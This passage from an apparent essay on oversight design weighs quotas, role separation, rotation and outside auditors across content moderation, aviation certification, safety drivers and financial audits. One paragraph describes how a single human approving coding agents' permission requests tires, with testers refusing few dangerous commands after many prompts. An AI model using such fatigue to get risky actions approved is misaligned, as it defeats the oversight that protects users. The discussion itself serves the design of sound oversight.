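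Dropping a quota can cost much more. At CPL, where Valera Zaicev's daily target rose about fivefold, returning to the old target would mean employing five moderators for every one there now, or leaving most posts waiting for review. A platform that can't afford the extra moderators could keep fast targets for spam and drop them for threats and hate speech, where an extra minute is more likely to change the decision.

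Separating roles can also concentrate fatigue. Suppose six developers' coding agents each make 100 permission requests a day, and one person reviews them all. At 33 seconds per request, the time people took with the better display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer would need five and a half hours a day. The reviewer has no deadline to meet, but will have passed 50 prompts by mid-morning, and Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after that many. Separation makes sense only if software first cuts the number of requests, or if several people share the work.

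A more basic objection is that outsiders know less about the system they monitor. Boeing's unit members can certify aircraft because they know how the company designs and builds them, and a government inspector with the same knowledge would be hard to find and slow to train. Protecting insiders from pressure can also cut them off from information. The FAA's expert panel found that some unit members and their colleagues had become reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, and that people sometimes perceived a heated technical argument as interference. Rotation has a similar drawback for safety drivers, who learn on the road which unusual behaviors a car corrects without help. A driver new to a car may take over needlessly or wait too long.

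Longer assignments can recover some of that knowledge. If an auditor needs ten days to learn a company's system and 20 days a year to audit it, the work takes 30 days a year when the auditor changes every year and an average of about 23 when the auditor changes every three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a client's books. The auditor would also have more time to grow friendly with the client, so back-checks would matter more. They caution that back-checks could also weaken over the years if the people doing them began to collude with the auditors.

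An organization can make its insiders more independent without replacing them. Experienced staff could stay in the car or at the screen while someone outside the project sets their pay, hears their complaints and investigates any retaliation. Outsiders could recheck a small random sample of recordings, with enough time and access to company records to understand them. A project manager could still ask for fewer takeovers, but would not decide the driver's bonus or choose which recordings the outsiders watched.
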